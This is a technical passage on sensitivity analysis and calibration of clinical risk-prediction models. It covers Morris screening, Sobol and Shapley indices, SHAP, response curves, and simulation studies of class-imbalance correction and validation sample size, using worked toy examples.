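A local analysis measures how the predicted risk responds to small changes in a single patient's inputs. In the invented logistic regression for death within 30 days, the predicted risk p rises with age at a rate of 0.04 × p × (1 − p) per year. That is 0.4 percentage points a year for the 70-year-old woman with a 12% risk, but 1 point a year for a patient with a 50% risk, so neither figure describes the model as a whole. Local figures are also hard to compare across inputs. One more emergency visit would add about 3.5 points to the woman's risk, but visits are not necessarily more important than age, because patients'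 ages differ by decades and their visits by only a few. Venton and Wright (2024), in *Good practice in sensitivity analysis for metrology*, warn that such coefficients mean little until the analyst knows how much each input varies. In a random forest, the local rate is zero almost everywhere, because the predicted risk changes only in jumps.

A global sensitivity analysis varies all the inputs together. The analyst has to choose which values each input can take and how often it takes them, and the results depend on that choice as well as on the model.

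A smaller invented model makes the methods easier to follow:

risk = 0.1 + 0.2x + 0.3bx

Here x is a single attribute, a severity score from 0 to 1 with every value equally common. The other attribute, b, is 1 for the half of patients who have diabetes and 0 for the rest. Severity and diabetes are unrelated. As severity goes from 0 to 1, predicted risk rises from 10% to 30% in patients without diabetes and from 10% to 60% in patients with it.

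### Changing one input at a time

The simplest method starts from a baseline patient and moves each input in turn to a low value and a high value, while the others stay at the baseline. With k inputs this takes 2k predictions. For each input the analyst calculates

(risk at high value − risk at low value) ÷ (high value − low value)

For a baseline patient with a severity of 0.5 and no diabetes, raising severity (x) from 0 to 1 adds 20 percentage points and raising diabetes (b) from 0 to 1 adds 15, so severity looks more important. If the baseline severity is 0.9, severity still adds 20 points but diabetes adds 27, which reverses the ranking. If the baseline patient has diabetes, severity adds 50 points. The results differ because the two inputs interact, which an analyst who tried only one baseline would not discover.

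The method remains popular. Venton and Wright cite a review of 280 highly cited papers on sensitivity analysis from 2012 to 2017, 34% of which used the method.

### Morris screening

Morris's method, published in 1991, also changes one input at a time, but from many starting points. The analyst first rescales every input to run from 0 to 1 and divides each range into a few levels. *Space-Filling One-Factor-At-A-Time Designs* (2026) gives a compact definition of the quantity the method measures, the elementary effect of input i:

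elementary effect = (risk after moving input i by Δ − risk before) ÷ Δ

The analyst starts from a random point and moves each input in turn by the fixed step Δ, leaving it at its new value. This trajectory takes k + 1 predictions and yields one elementary effect for each of the k inputs. The analyst then repeats the process from other random points. *An Open Reliability Atlas of Sensitivity and Failure Modes* (2026), a study of a physiology simulator, used seven inputs with four levels each and a step of two-thirds of the range. Each cell of the study had 20 trajectories of eight runs, for a total of 160 simulations.

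In the two-input example, the elementary effect of x is 0.2 in patients without diabetes and 0.5 in patients with it, for a mean of 0.35 and a standard deviation of 0.15. The effect of b is 0.3x, so it ranges from 0 to 0.3 with a mean of 0.15. A mean far from zero shows that an input matters. If the effects also vary, the input's influence either depends on other inputs or is nonlinear, and Morris's method cannot show which. Here the cause is the interaction between x and b, because risk is linear in x within each group.

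Morris originally averaged each input's effects, which can make an important input look unimportant. For example, predicted risk might be lowest at a normal body temperature and rise equally on either side. Raising a below-normal temperature then lowers the risk, raising an above-normal one increases it, and the average effect is zero. *Sensitivity analysis methods in the biomedical sciences* (2020) explains that later researchers instead used the mean of the absolute effects, written μ*, so that effects of opposite sign no longer cancel.

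Morris's method requires few model runs. Francom and Nachtsheim (2025), in *A Review and Comparison of Different Sensitivity Analysis Techniques in Practice*, applied it to a ten-input model of the strength of materials. With 44 runs, they identified the same three leading inputs as an analysis that used two million. Because it needs so few runs, analysts mostly use the method for screening, which means setting aside the inputs that hardly matter before a more exact analysis.

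However, the method is a poor test of smoothness. If ages run from 20 to 95, a step of two-thirds of the range is 50 years. A model's predicted risks could vary erratically from one year of age to the next, and the elementary effects would barely show it.

### Sobol indices

Sobol indices show how much of the variance in predicted risk comes from each input. In the two-input example, the predicted risks of many randomly drawn patients have a mean of 0.275 and a variance of 0.0177.

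The first-order index of input i is

S_i = Var(E(p, given x_i)) ÷ Var(p)

To calculate the numerator, the analyst fixes the input at one value, averages the predicted risk over all the other inputs, repeats this for every value of the input, and takes the variance of the averages. For severity, the average over patients with and without diabetes is 0.1 + 0.35x, with variance 0.35² ÷ 12 = 0.0102. For diabetes, the averages are 0.20 without it and 0.35 with it, with variance 0.15² ÷ 4 = 0.0056. The rest of the total variance comes from the interaction between severity and diabetes.

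| Source | Variance of predicted risk | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Severity (x) alone | 0.0102 | 57.6% |
| Diabetes (b) alone | 0.0056 | 31.8% |
| Interaction of x and b | 0.0019 | 10.6% |
| All | 0.0177 | 100% |

The total index adds every interaction in which the input takes part:

T_i = E(Var(p, given all inputs except x_i)) ÷ Var(p)

The total index of input i is the share of variance that would remain, on average, if the analyst knew all of the patient's inputs except i. It is 0.68 for severity and 0.42 for diabetes, compared with first-order indices of 0.58 and 0.32. The total indices sum to more than 1 because both include the interaction between the two inputs. A total index well above the first-order index shows that an input interacts with others, and a total index of zero means that the input has no influence on the variance.

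Real models rarely allow such neat algebra, so analysts estimate the indices by sampling. Venton and Wright describe the standard scheme. The analyst draws two tables of M random patients, A and B, then makes a hybrid table for each input by taking A and replacing that input's column with the column from B. The estimates for input i come from comparing predictions row by row:

Var(E(p, given x_i)) ≈ average of p(B) × (p(hybrid) − p(A))

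E(Var(p, given all inputs except x_i)) ≈ ½ × average of (p(A) − p(hybrid))²

Suppose the first row of A is a patient with a severity of 0.2 and no diabetes, whose risk is 14%, and the first row of B is a patient with a severity of 0.9 and diabetes, whose risk is 55%. The hybrid patient for severity has a severity of 0.9, no diabetes, and a risk of 28%. Patient A and the hybrid differ only in severity, so the squared difference of 14 points between their risks is due to severity, including its interactions. The hybrid and patient B have only severity in common, so any covariance between their risks across many rows comes from severity alone. Over enough rows, the averages approach 0.0102 for severity alone and 0.0121 with interactions included. Dividing by 0.0177 gives 0.58 and 0.68.

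With k inputs, the scheme needs M × (k + 2) predictions. *Cardiovascular function changes following lung resection* (2025) analysed five parameters of a heart and circulation model using 3,670,016 parameter sets, which is (5 + 2) × 524,288. That many runs would be impractical if each took an hour, so engineers often replace a slow simulation with a fast approximation, called an emulator or metamodel. A trained clinical model usually returns a prediction in a fraction of a second, so analysts can test it directly.

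With a small sample, estimated sensitivity indices can fall below 0 or above 1, which is impossible for the true indices. Venton and Wright advise against rounding these estimates to 0 or 1, as some analysts do, because a single estimate that has not converged cannot be used to predict its final value. They recommend increasing the sample size until the indices converge. They also suggest adding a dummy input that the model does not use. Its true index is zero, so any other estimate shows the size of the sampling error.

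Miao and Matveev (2025), in *Application of Sensitivity Analysis Methods for Studying Neural Network Models*, computed Sobol indices for a small neural network that predicts diabetes from eight attributes. They increased the sample size from 128 to 65,536 points, until they judged the estimates stable. Glucose, body mass index and age had the largest first-order indices. The network was 82.5% accurate on 200 test patients. When they retrained it on those three attributes and insulin, accuracy was about 80%. When they used only the other four attributes, it was about 69%.

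The experiment supports the ranking, but not the researchers' claim that sensitivity analysis can check whether a model captures causal relationships. The indices describe only the model, so they cannot show this by themselves. The insulin result is also in doubt. Of the five patients whose records the paper prints, three have an insulin level of 0 and one has a skin thickness of 0. These zeros are almost certainly missing values, so part of the network's response to insulin may be a response to whether anyone measured it.

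### Direction, smoothness and size

If severity, x, is replaced by 1 − x in the two-input model, the sickest patients get the lowest predicted risks, and a hospital that used the model would send its nurses to the wrong homes. Every Sobol index stays the same, however, because x and 1 − x are both uniformly distributed from 0 to 1, so the predicted risks have the same variance from the same sources.

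The Sobol indices also don't measure smoothness. Suppose we cut the severity scale into 1,000 slices, shuffle them, and have the model use each patient's shuffled severity. The predicted risk then jumps erratically as severity rises, but no index changes, because the shuffled scores are still spread evenly between 0 and 1. A developer could therefore report a full set of Sobol indices under Wojtusiak's checklist without learning whether the model is smooth, even though the checklist's stated aim is to find that out.

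Venton and Wright, drawing on an earlier review, list identifying the most important inputs, determining the direction of change and assessing stability as separate questions. They suggest using the signs of local derivatives to find the direction, and leave stability to specialised methods that their guide does not cover.

The indices are also relative. If the model's output were divided by 100, so that risks ran from 0.1% to 0.6%, the indices would stay at 0.58 and 0.32. The heart and circulation study warns that a parameter can have a high index even though it hardly changes the output, if the other parameters change it even less. It recommends reading the local and global results side by side.

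An input can also have low indices because the condition it records is rare. Suppose that 1% of patients have diabetes instead of half. The model is unchanged, and diabetes still doubles the risk of the most severely ill patients from 30% to 60%. But its first-order index falls from 0.32 to 0.06 and its total index from 0.42 to 0.08, because so few patients have diabetes that it contributes little to the variance. An analyst who used these indices to screen inputs might drop diabetes from the model, which would harm the patients who have it.

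Finally, the indices depend on the scale of the output. The logistic regression for 30-day death adds up its inputs to get a score, so the inputs don't interact on that scale. After the model converts the score to a probability, an extra year of age changes the risk more for some patients than for others, and interactions appear. A paper should therefore state whether the researchers analysed the score or the probability. The delta index avoids this problem. It compares the whole distribution of predicted risks with the distribution when one input is fixed, and takes half the area between the two curves, averaged over the input's values. Francom and Nachtsheim point out that taking the logarithm of the output leaves the delta index unchanged. In their materials model, using the delta index also changed the ranking, moving one input from third place to second.

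### Discrete attributes

Computing Sobol indices requires only a distribution for each input. The analyst draws values at random and averages over them, which works as well for sex or tumour grade as for age. The discrete input b in the two-input example needed no special treatment.

*Mixed-Variable Global Sensitivity Analysis For Knowledge Discovery And Efficient Combinatorial Materials Design* (2023) checked this on a standard test function with known sensitivity indices. The researchers turned two of the function's three continuous inputs into categories with a limited number of levels. The estimated indices closely matched the true values for the discrete version and approached those for the continuous version as the researchers added levels.

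Morris's method is more demanding because it moves an input by a step. A yes/no attribute has only one step. Tumour grades have an order, so a step from grade 1 to grade 3 makes sense, but the analyst has to assume how far apart the grades are. An attribute such as hospital ward type has neither order nor distance. If the analyst numbers the wards from 1 to 4, a step of two-thirds of the range goes from ward 1 to ward 3. Renumbering the wards would then change the elementary effects without changing the model.

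Many models store a categorical attribute as several yes/no columns, which is called one-hot encoding. Admission type might become three columns for emergency, planned and transfer, with a 1 in the column that applies and a 0 in the others. These columns have to change together. Sampling them independently would generate eight combinations, of which only three describe a possible patient. The other five have no admission type or more than one, so the model's response to them is meaningless. An analyst can avoid this by drawing the admission type first and then filling in the columns, so that the three columns count as one input. Similarly, if the computer calculates body mass index from height and weight, the analyst can draw those two values first and then calculate the index.

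According to Scholbeck and colleagues, grouping inputs has been an important topic in sensitivity analysis for decades but has only recently attracted attention in machine learning. Morris's method and Sobol indices both extend to groups of inputs.

The definition of stability in Wojtusiak's checklist suits only continuous attributes, because a change from "no diabetes" to "diabetes" cannot be small. For a discrete attribute, the analyst can check only whether the predicted risk changes in the right direction and by a plausible amount.

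### Correlated attributes

The division of variance in the two-input example relied on severity and diabetes being unrelated. Clinical attributes are usually related. For example, older patients have more diseases, and the results of blood tests for the same organ rise and fall together.

Suppose a model adds up two blood tests of kidney function, creatinine and urea, after rescaling each to have a variance of 1. If the tests were independent, each would have first-order and total indices of 0.5. If their correlation is 0.8, each has a first-order index of 0.9 and a total index of 0.1. The first-order indices then sum to 1.8, so they cannot be shares of the output variance, and each test's total index is smaller than its first-order index.

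Both figures have a sensible explanation. Knowing the creatinine level also reveals most of the urea level, so creatinine on its own accounts for 90% of the variance. Once the urea level is known, creatinine adds little. What has disappeared is a single division of the variance into separate parts, because much of it belongs to both tests at once. Venton and Wright conclude that variance decomposition is not suitable when inputs are correlated. *Why Model Credibility Isn't Enough* (2026) likewise lists independent inputs as a condition for Sobol indices, along with a single numerical output. (ADNEX, with its five categories, would need a set of indices for each.)

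Shapley effects offer a way to share out the variance anyway. They come from game theory, where the Shapley value divides a team's winnings among its players. In this case the inputs are the players and the variance is the prize. The analyst reveals the inputs one at a time, records how much additional variance each one explains, and averages the results over every possible order:

Shapley effect of input i = average over all orders of (share explained with input i − share explained just before)

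Whichever of creatinine and urea comes first explains 90% and the other the remaining 10%, so each has a Shapley effect of 0.5, the average over the two orders. Shapley effects are never negative and always sum to 1. In the two-input model, where the inputs are independent, severity gets 0.63 and diabetes 0.37, with their interaction split equally between them. Borgonovo, Plischke and Rabitti (2024), in *The many Shapley values for explainable artificial intelligence*, note that with independent inputs the Shapley effect always falls between the first-order and total indices. Shapley effects take a lot of computation because a model with 20 attributes has more than a million subsets of attributes, so analysts rely on approximations.

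Shapley effects can also mislead an audit, because they can be positive for an input the model never uses. For example, a model might use creatinine alone, while the analyst also includes urea, which has a correlation of 0.8 with creatinine. Urea explains 64% of the variance (0.8 squared) when it comes first and none when it comes second, so its Shapley effect is the average, 0.32. A hospital checking whether a model used patients' ethnicity or insurance status could get a false alarm in the same way.

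*Shapley effects and proportional marginal effects for global sensitivity analysis* (Foucault, Il Idrissi and colleagues, 2023) compares Shapley effects with proportional marginal effects, which give an unused input a share of zero. The researchers studied software that estimates the radiation dose to children's organs from CT scans. Its inputs are continuous, discrete and categorical, including the patient's age and sex and the scanner model, and some depend on each other. Proportional marginal effects separated the important inputs from the others more clearly than Shapley effects did. The researchers consider the two measures complementary because Shapley effects include the information an input carries about other inputs, while proportional marginal effects are better at identifying inputs that the model doesn't use.

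Correlation also causes trouble before the analyst calculates any indices. If the analyst draws every input independently, many of the resulting patients could not exist, such as a 25-year-old with a 90-year-old's medical history. The model never learned from such patients, so its predictions for them have no basis in data. Scholbeck and colleagues question the value of explaining these predictions if the model reflects nothing real in that region, even if the explanation accurately describes what the model does. One of their suggestions is to calculate elementary effects only where the training data are dense.

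Another option is to use only observed records, without generating artificial patients. In *Learning Global Sensitivity Indices from Observational Data*, Vannucci (2026) fits a machine-learning model to the records and estimates first-order indices from it. A second index measures how much predictive performance depends on each attribute's availability, across different subsets of the other attributes. Vannucci proves that this index can identify the relevant attributes, but the proof assumes independent inputs, so it does not cover most clinical data.

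### SHAP, permutation importance and delta-XAI

Clinical papers report Sobol indices much less often than SHAP values and permutation importance, two measures that came from machine learning. Scholbeck and colleagues count these two measures as forms of sensitivity analysis, and criticise machine-learning researchers for not fully crediting related work in that older field.

SHAP applies the Shapley value to one patient's prediction. It splits the difference between the patient's predicted risk and the average risk into a contribution from each of the patient's attributes. In the two-input model, a patient with a severity of 0.9 and diabetes has a predicted risk of 55%, which is 27.5 points above the average of 27.5%. SHAP assigns 17 of those points to severity and 10.5 to diabetes. Unlike Sobol indices, SHAP values show whether an attribute raises or lowers the prediction. In the reversed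 model, the same patient's severity would get −17 points, and a doctor could see at once that something was wrong.

When attributes are correlated, SHAP values depend on how the analyst averages over the unknown ones. To estimate severity's contribution when diabetes is unknown, the analyst can average over all patients or only over patients of similar severity. Francom and Nachtsheim define SHAP by the second method, while Borgonovo and colleagues attribute the first to the original SHAP paper. The two methods agree when inputs are independent. If inputs are correlated, readers of a paper that reports "SHAP values" without further detail cannot tell which method it used.

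Permutation importance measures how much an input affects the model's performance instead of its output, so it does need outcomes. The analyst shuffles one attribute's values among the patients and records how much worse the model performs. If the risks in the two-input model are correct, its Brier score averages 0.182. Shuffling severity raises it to 0.206, and shuffling diabetes raises it to 0.197. These increases are proportional to the total Sobol indices, as they always are when the risks are correct, the inputs are independent and performance is measured by the Brier score.

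Permutation importance and the Sobol index can give different results when the model is wrong. The reversed model has a Brier score of 0.230, and shuffling severity improves it to 0.206. The permutation importance of severity would therefore be negative, revealing the reversal, while the Sobol index would still rank severity first. But shuffling, like independent sampling, breaks the correlations between attributes and produces impossible patients.

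Scholbeck and colleagues observe that machine learning has no agreed definition of a feature's true importance, and that scores from different methods often cannot be compared. Rankings can also change when developers retrain the same kind of model. Sensitivity analysts, by contrast, usually begin with a stated purpose, such as finding the inputs that matter most or those they can safely hold constant, and then choose a measure that suits it.

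A recent proposal shows how much the purpose matters. De Carlo, Parimbelli and colleagues (2024), in *Introducing δ-XAI*, adapted the delta index to explain one patient's prediction. For a yes/no decision, their index for an attribute is

(probability of a risk above the threshold when the attribute has this patient's value) − (probability of a risk above the threshold overall)

In the two-input model with a threshold of 30%, the overall probability of crossing the threshold is 0.3. It rises to 0.6 if every patient has diabetes and to 0.5 if every patient has a severity of 0.9. The patient with both therefore gets scores equal to these increases, 0.3 for diabetes and 0.2 for severity. SHAP ranked severity first for the same patient because it explains the size of the risk rather than the chance of crossing the threshold.

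De Carlo and colleagues tested their method, Delta-XAI, only on simulated linear models and compared it with Shapley values. One model was 1000 × X1 + 50 × X2 + 50 × X3, where each input averages zero, and the case to explain had values of 0, 0 and 2. Shapley values gave most credit to X3, the only input that differed from its average. Delta-XAI gave most credit to X1, because an unusual value of X1 would have made a prediction of 100 very unlikely. The researchers consider this an advantage, but a doctor who wants to know why a patient's risk is above average might prefer the Shapley answer. The test involved no clinical data or users, so it cannot show which answer is more helpful.

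They also present the delta index as robust to correlated features. However, their published algorithm fixes an attribute by writing the patient's value into every record and leaving the other attributes unchanged. This would assign an 85-year-old's age to the records of 30-year-olds, so the method can create the same impossible patients as competing methods.

### Response curves

A response curve plots predicted risk as one input changes, and it can show both direction and smoothness, which Sobol indices leave out.

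An individual curve, or individual conditional expectation, plots a model's predictions for one patient as one attribute varies across its range and the others stay fixed. In the two-input model, the prediction rises with severity from 10% to 30% for a patient without diabetes and from 10% to 60% for a patient with diabetes.

Partial dependence averages the individual curves over all patients:

partial dependence at value v = average predicted risk after setting the attribute to v for everyone

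For severity, the partial dependence curve is the line 0.1 + 0.35x, the same average used to compute the first-order Sobol index. With independent inputs, that index is the variance of the curve divided by the variance of the predictions. Because the index is a single number, it doesn't show the curve's shape.

Averaging can hide faults in a model. If predicted risk rose with severity in half the patients and fell equally steeply in the other half, the partial dependence curve would be flat. Averaging can also make a jagged model look smooth. A random forest might raise one patient's risk abruptly at 68, another's at 71 and a third's at 74, but the average over thousands of patients would rise gradually. A developer therefore has to look at individual curves to test for smoothness.

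Partial dependence has the usual problem with correlation as well. To calculate it at the age of 90, the analyst sets everyone's age to 90, including that of a woman who has just given birth. Accumulated local effects avoid this by using only patients who are already near the age in question:

ALE(v) = sum, from the lowest age up to v, of the average change in predicted risk across each narrow age band

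For the band from 68 to 70, the analyst takes the patients in that age range, calculates each one's risk at 68 and at 70, and averages the differences. Adding the average differences from band to band produces the curve. Francom and Nachtsheim recommend accumulated local effects over the equivalent Sobol plots when inputs are dependent. The curve is still an average, however, and wide bands can hide sudden jumps.

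Borgonovo and colleagues show that an attribute's importance can vary with age, which a single global index would conceal. They trained a neural network on the insurance premiums of 986 people, using ten attributes such as age, weight, diabetes and organ transplants, most of them discrete. At each age, they took the people with the lowest and highest premiums and used Shapley values to explain the difference. A transplant was the most important reason for a high premium, but only after the age of 30. Weight was the second most important after the age of 50, while chronic disease mattered more among younger people. The model predicted a price rather than a risk, but the importance of attributes could also vary with age in a clinical model.

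### The C-LACE2 age plot

Wojtusiak plots predicted mortality against age for C-LACE2, a model that estimates the risk of death within 30 days of leaving hospital. The lines showing the average prediction at each year of age are full of spikes. Wojtusiak writes that the model "appears unstable" in this form but is smooth when the averages cover patients in a five-year age window. He attributes the spikes to the small number of patients at each age.

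That explanation is plausible. Suppose there are ten patients at each age, and the predicted risks of patients of the same age have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. An average over one year of age would then be off by about 3 points by chance, and an average over five years by about 1.4, so even a logistic regression would produce a spiky line.

But if chance can cause the spikes, neither the spikes nor their disappearance is evidence about the model's stability. For example, a faulty model could add 5 points to the risk of everyone with an odd age and subtract 5 points from everyone with an even age. A patient's predicted risk would then swing by 10 points at every birthday. With equal numbers of patients at each age, a five-year window would reduce the disturbance to 1 point in either direction, and the plot would look smooth despite the fault.

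The plot compares different people. Patients aged 85 differ from those aged 60 in their diseases, blood tests and medicines as well as their ages. The line could rise steeply even if C-LACE2 did not use age at all, provided it used attributes that are more common in old age. The plot is therefore not a response curve in the sense above, because nobody changed a patient's age while keeping the rest of the record fixed.

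The plot shows the risks the model gives to patients of each age, not the isolated effect of age. Adding the proportion of patients who died at each age would help check calibration by age group. To isolate the effect of age, Wojtusiak could have drawn individual curves for a sample of patients, which would show any jumps directly, and accumulated local effects for the overall trend. Tests that alter patient records apply the same principle to several attributes at once.

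## Simulation studies of miscalibration and sample size

Hospital records show whether a patient died, but not the patient's risk of dying. In a simulation, the researcher knows each artificial patient's true risk because they wrote the formula that calculates it from the patient's attributes. The computer draws each outcome at random according to that risk, and the researcher trains a model on the resulting records. They can then test the model on as many new artificial patients as they like, repeat the simulation thousands of times, and change one feature of the data at a time. Researchers have used this method to find out what causes miscalibration and how large a study has to be to detect it.

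### Overfitting

*The harms of class imbalance corrections for machine learning based prediction models* (Carriero, Luijken and colleagues, 2024) simulated 18 scenarios with 2,000 datasets each. One scenario had eight predictors and 247 training patients, about 49 of whom had the outcome. This was the minimum sample size recommended by a standard formula, but the models still overfitted. In new patients, the median calibration slope was 0.85 for logistic regression and 0.79 for XGBoost, which adds up many small decision trees. With a slope of 0.85, when the model gives one patient ten times the odds of another, the true ratio is about seven.

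### Balancing the data for rare outcomes

If 1% of patients have the outcome, a model that calls everyone low-risk is 99% accurate. Many developers see this imbalance as a defect in the data and balance the groups with and without the outcome before training. Undersampling discards patients without the outcome at random until the groups are equal in size. Oversampling duplicates patients who have the outcome. SMOTE, a popular variant of oversampling, creates artificial patients whose attributes lie between those of two similar real patients with the outcome.

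Balancing changes the event rate in the training data to 50%, and the model's predictions reflect that rate. If the true proportion of patients with the outcome is π, a logistic regression trained on balanced data adds roughly ln((1 − π) ÷ π) to every patient's logit. When 10% of patients die, this multiplies everyone's predicted odds by nine. The 70-year-old woman whose risk of death was 12% would get a predicted risk of 55%. A hospital with a threshold of 10% would send a nurse to every patient with a true risk above 1.2%.

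Van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues (2022), in *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models*, measured how balancing the classes affects calibration in 24 simulated scenarios. They trained logistic regressions on 2,500 or 5,000 patients with 3 to 24 predictors, and tested them on 100,000 new patients. The median calibration intercepts were between −0.05 and 0.03 without balancing, and close to the values given by the formula with it.

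| Patients with the outcome | Intercept expected from the formula | Median intercepts after balancing |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | −4.6 | −4.5 or lower |
| 10% | −2.2 | −2.1 or lower |
| 30% | −0.8 | −0.7 or lower |

Balancing did not improve discrimination. The median AUROC of models trained on the original data was never lower than that of models trained on balanced data. Balanced models do detect more cases at a threshold of 50%, but lowering the threshold of the original model achieves the same result. Van den Goorbergh and colleagues showed this with real data on ovarian tumours, about 20% of which were malignant. At a threshold of 50%, a model trained on the original data detected only 31% of the cancers. Either lowering the threshold to 19.2% or balancing the data raised this to between 69% and 75%, with similar numbers of false alarms. But the balanced models overestimated risk so much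 that, at thresholds of 30% or more, using them to refer women was worse than referring no one.

Reweighting makes each patient with the outcome count several times during training, without copying their record. In a logistic regression, giving a patient a weight of nine is the same as including nine copies, so reweighting should cause the same overestimation. Neither simulation tested reweighting directly.

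Carriero and colleagues extended the tests to other algorithms, including two with undersampling built in. Balancing again led to overestimated risks, except in a random forest trained on oversampled data. Balancing also improved how some algorithms ranked patients. When 2% of patients had the outcome, undersampling raised the median AUROC of a support vector machine (an algorithm that looks for a boundary between two groups) from 0.71 to 0.84. However, logistic regression reached 0.84 on the original data.

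### Whether recalibration repairs the damage

A shift that is the same for every patient should be easy to remove. Van den Goorbergh and colleagues recalibrated each balanced model by refitting only its intercept on the original training data, and the median calibration intercepts returned to between −0.07 and 0.03, except in one scenario where undersampling left about 25 patients with the outcome and 25 without it to fit a model with 24 predictors. With so few patients, some combination of predictors can separate the two groups perfectly, and an ordinary logistic regression then has no stable solution.

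Recalibrating the intercept cannot correct risks that are too spread out, because it moves every logit by the same amount. Carriero and colleagues found that it left the calibration slopes unchanged. These are their median slopes for 1,797 training patients, about 36 of whom had the outcome:

| Algorithm | Original data | Undersampling | Oversampling | SMOTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.90 | 0.54 | 0.72 | 0.62 |
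| Support vector machine | 1.41 | 0.96 | 0.14 | 0.16 |
| Random forest | 0.63 | 1.18 | 0.53 | 0.48 |
| XGBoost | 0.84 | 0.52 | 0.25 | 0.22 |

After SMOTE, a tenfold difference in the odds predicted by XGBoost corresponded to a less than twofold difference in the true odds. But undersampling brought the calibration slopes of the support vector machine and the random forest closer to 1, and after recalibration these models were sometimes slightly better than those trained on the original data. A developer could also refit the slope with Platt scaling, a common method, but neither simulation included this.

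Another option is to calculate the shift from the sampling rate and subtract it. *Challenges in the calibration of tree-based models for imbalanced classification* (2024) shows that this kind of correction fails for random forests trained on undersampled data. In wildfire records, the corrected model's average prediction depended on a setting, the number of predictors considered at each split.

Results from real patients largely match the simulations. In *Tipping the Balance*, Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues (2026) retrained models on ten clinical datasets of 605,842 patients. Balancing barely changed the AUROC but raised the median Brier score by 0.029 to 0.080, depending on the method. For coronary artery disease, which 11.1% of patients had, the formula above predicts an intercept of −2.08, and the balanced versions of the basic model had intercepts from −2.05 to −2.12.

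One dataset was an exception. For a random forest that predicted low blood sugar in intensive care, undersampling raised the AUROC from 0.88 to 0.91 and the calibration slope from 0.11 to 0.56, but worsened the Brier score from 0.016 to 0.118. Andersen and colleagues did not test whether recalibration could have removed the overestimation while keeping the better ranking.

### Random forests

That forest's slope of 0.11 on the original data shows that a random forest can be badly calibrated even without balancing. *Understanding overfitting in random forest for probability estimation* (Barreñada, Dhiman and colleagues, 2024) studied the problem in 192 scenarios, with 1,000 training datasets in each. The scenarios varied in the type and number of predictors, the training sample size (200 or 4,000 patients) and the minimum node size, which limits how finely each tree can divide the patients.

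In most scenarios, the forests ranked their own training patients almost perfectly, with median AUROCs between 0.97 and 1. This happens because each tree uses a bootstrap sample of about 63% of the patients, so about 63% of the trees include any given patient. If the trees are deep, those that include a patient predict a risk near 100% if the patient died and near 0% if not. Suppose the other 37% of trees predict 20% for everyone. A training patient who died then gets about 0.63 × 100% + 0.37 × 20% = 70%, and one who survived gets about 7%. These risks rank the patients perfectly but are too close together, because everyone at 70% died and everyone at 7% survived. As a result, the median calibration slopes in the training data were all above 1, and reached 19.4.

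In new patients, the median slopes ranged from 0.45 to 2.34 and had almost no correlation with the slopes in the training data (−0.11). A developer therefore cannot predict a forest's calibration from its performance on the patients used to build it. More data did not reliably improve calibration. Forests with a slope above 1 after training on 200 patients had an even higher slope after training on 4,000, whereas with logistic regression the slope approaches 1 as the sample grows.

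The same study is also relevant to whether predictions are stable when inputs change. Barreñada and colleagues mapped the predicted risks of forests trained on real data about ovarian tumours, head injuries and strokes. The risks rose in sharp local peaks around individual training patients who had the outcome, while those from logistic regression changed smoothly. Isolated peaks barely reduced discrimination, since a new patient seldom falls exactly on one, but a patient who did would get a risk based largely on one training patient's outcome. They advise against fully grown trees for estimating probabilities. They mention recalibration on new data as a general remedy but did not test it.

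### How many patients a validation study needs

For many years, researchers chose the sample size of validation studies by a rule of thumb. *Sample size considerations for the external validation of a multivariable prognostic model* (Collins, Ogundimu and Altman, 2015) tested six published models on samples drawn repeatedly from a large real dataset. It recommended including at least 100 patients with the outcome, and ideally 200 or more.

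Simulations have shown that 100 events are often too few to assess calibration. *External validation of clinical prediction models* (Snell, Archer and colleagues, 2021) simulated validation studies of a perfectly calibrated model for deep vein thrombosis. With 100 events, the 95% confidence interval for the calibration slope had an average width of 0.46, so a typical interval ran from about 0.8 to 1.25. With 200 events, the average width was still 0.33. Reducing it to 0.2 required 531 events among 2,430 patients.

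Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, recommend choosing the precision first and then calculating the sample size. Their example is a model that predicts whether adults in hospital with covid-19 will deteriorate, which about 43% do. They wanted a confidence interval for the slope with a width of 0.3, such as 0.85 to 1.15. This requires a standard error (SE) of 0.3 ÷ (2 × 1.96) = 0.0765. For a well-calibrated model, the number of patients is

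n = 1 ÷ (SE² × average of p(1 − p) × V)

where V is the variance of logit(p) when each patient counts in proportion to p(1 − p). Riley and colleagues assumed that the predicted risks would be distributed as in an earlier validation study. For that distribution, the average of p(1 − p) is 0.1852 and V is 0.9716, so

n = 1 ÷ (0.07653² × 0.1852 × 0.9716) = 949 patients, including 408 events

The other measures needed fewer patients: 423 for the observed-to-expected ratio and 347 for the AUROC.

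The formula also shows why no fixed number of events is enough for every model. If the predicted risks are close together, V is small and the study has to be larger. In the simulations by Snell and colleagues, when the risks varied very little, the interval for the slope was more than 1 wide even with about 500 events.

Because a precise slope does not guarantee a precise curve, Riley and colleagues also simulated 100 calibration curves for the covid-19 model at each of several sample sizes. The model was perfectly calibrated, so all the variation among the curves was due to chance.

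| Patients | Events | Spread of the curves at most predicted risks |
|---|---|---|
| 233 | 100 | 20 to 25 percentage points |
| 466 | 200 | 15 to 20 points |
| 949 | 408 | 5 to 15 points |
| 2,137 | 918 | 5 to 10 points |

With 100 patients, the observed frequency for those with a predicted risk below 5% ranged from 0 to about 30%. A doctor looking at one such calibration curve could conclude that a sound model was dangerous. The researchers thought the small gain from more than doubling a sample of 949 would be hard to justify.

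### Why the expected calibration error is too high in small samples

Chance tends to raise the ECE, because gaps above and below the diagonal do not cancel.

Suppose a perfectly calibrated model gives everyone a risk near 30% and is tested on 500 patients in ten equal groups. In each group of 50, the observed frequency has a standard deviation of √(0.3 × 0.7 ÷ 50) ≈ 0.065. The average absolute deviation is about 0.8 times that, or 0.05, so the expected ECE is also about 0.05, although the true calibration error is almost zero. With 5,000 patients, the expected ECE falls to about 0.016.

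This bias can distort comparisons between models. If a second model were tested on 500 patients with risks near 2% instead of 30%, its expected ECE would be about 0.015. It would look three times better than the first model, though both are perfectly calibrated.

Using fewer groups reduces the effect of chance but can hide real errors, as merging the hospital's middle groups did. *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error* (2024) notes that, with unlimited data, grouping can only underestimate the true error. In simulations, *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) found that the number of groups that gives the least bias grows with the sample size.

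Smoothing reduces the bias but does not remove it. In the thrombosis simulations by Snell and colleagues, the integrated calibration index should have been zero, but it averaged 0.020 with 461 patients and 0.014 with 922. By the arithmetic above, an ECE with ten equal groups would have averaged about 0.04 with 461 patients.

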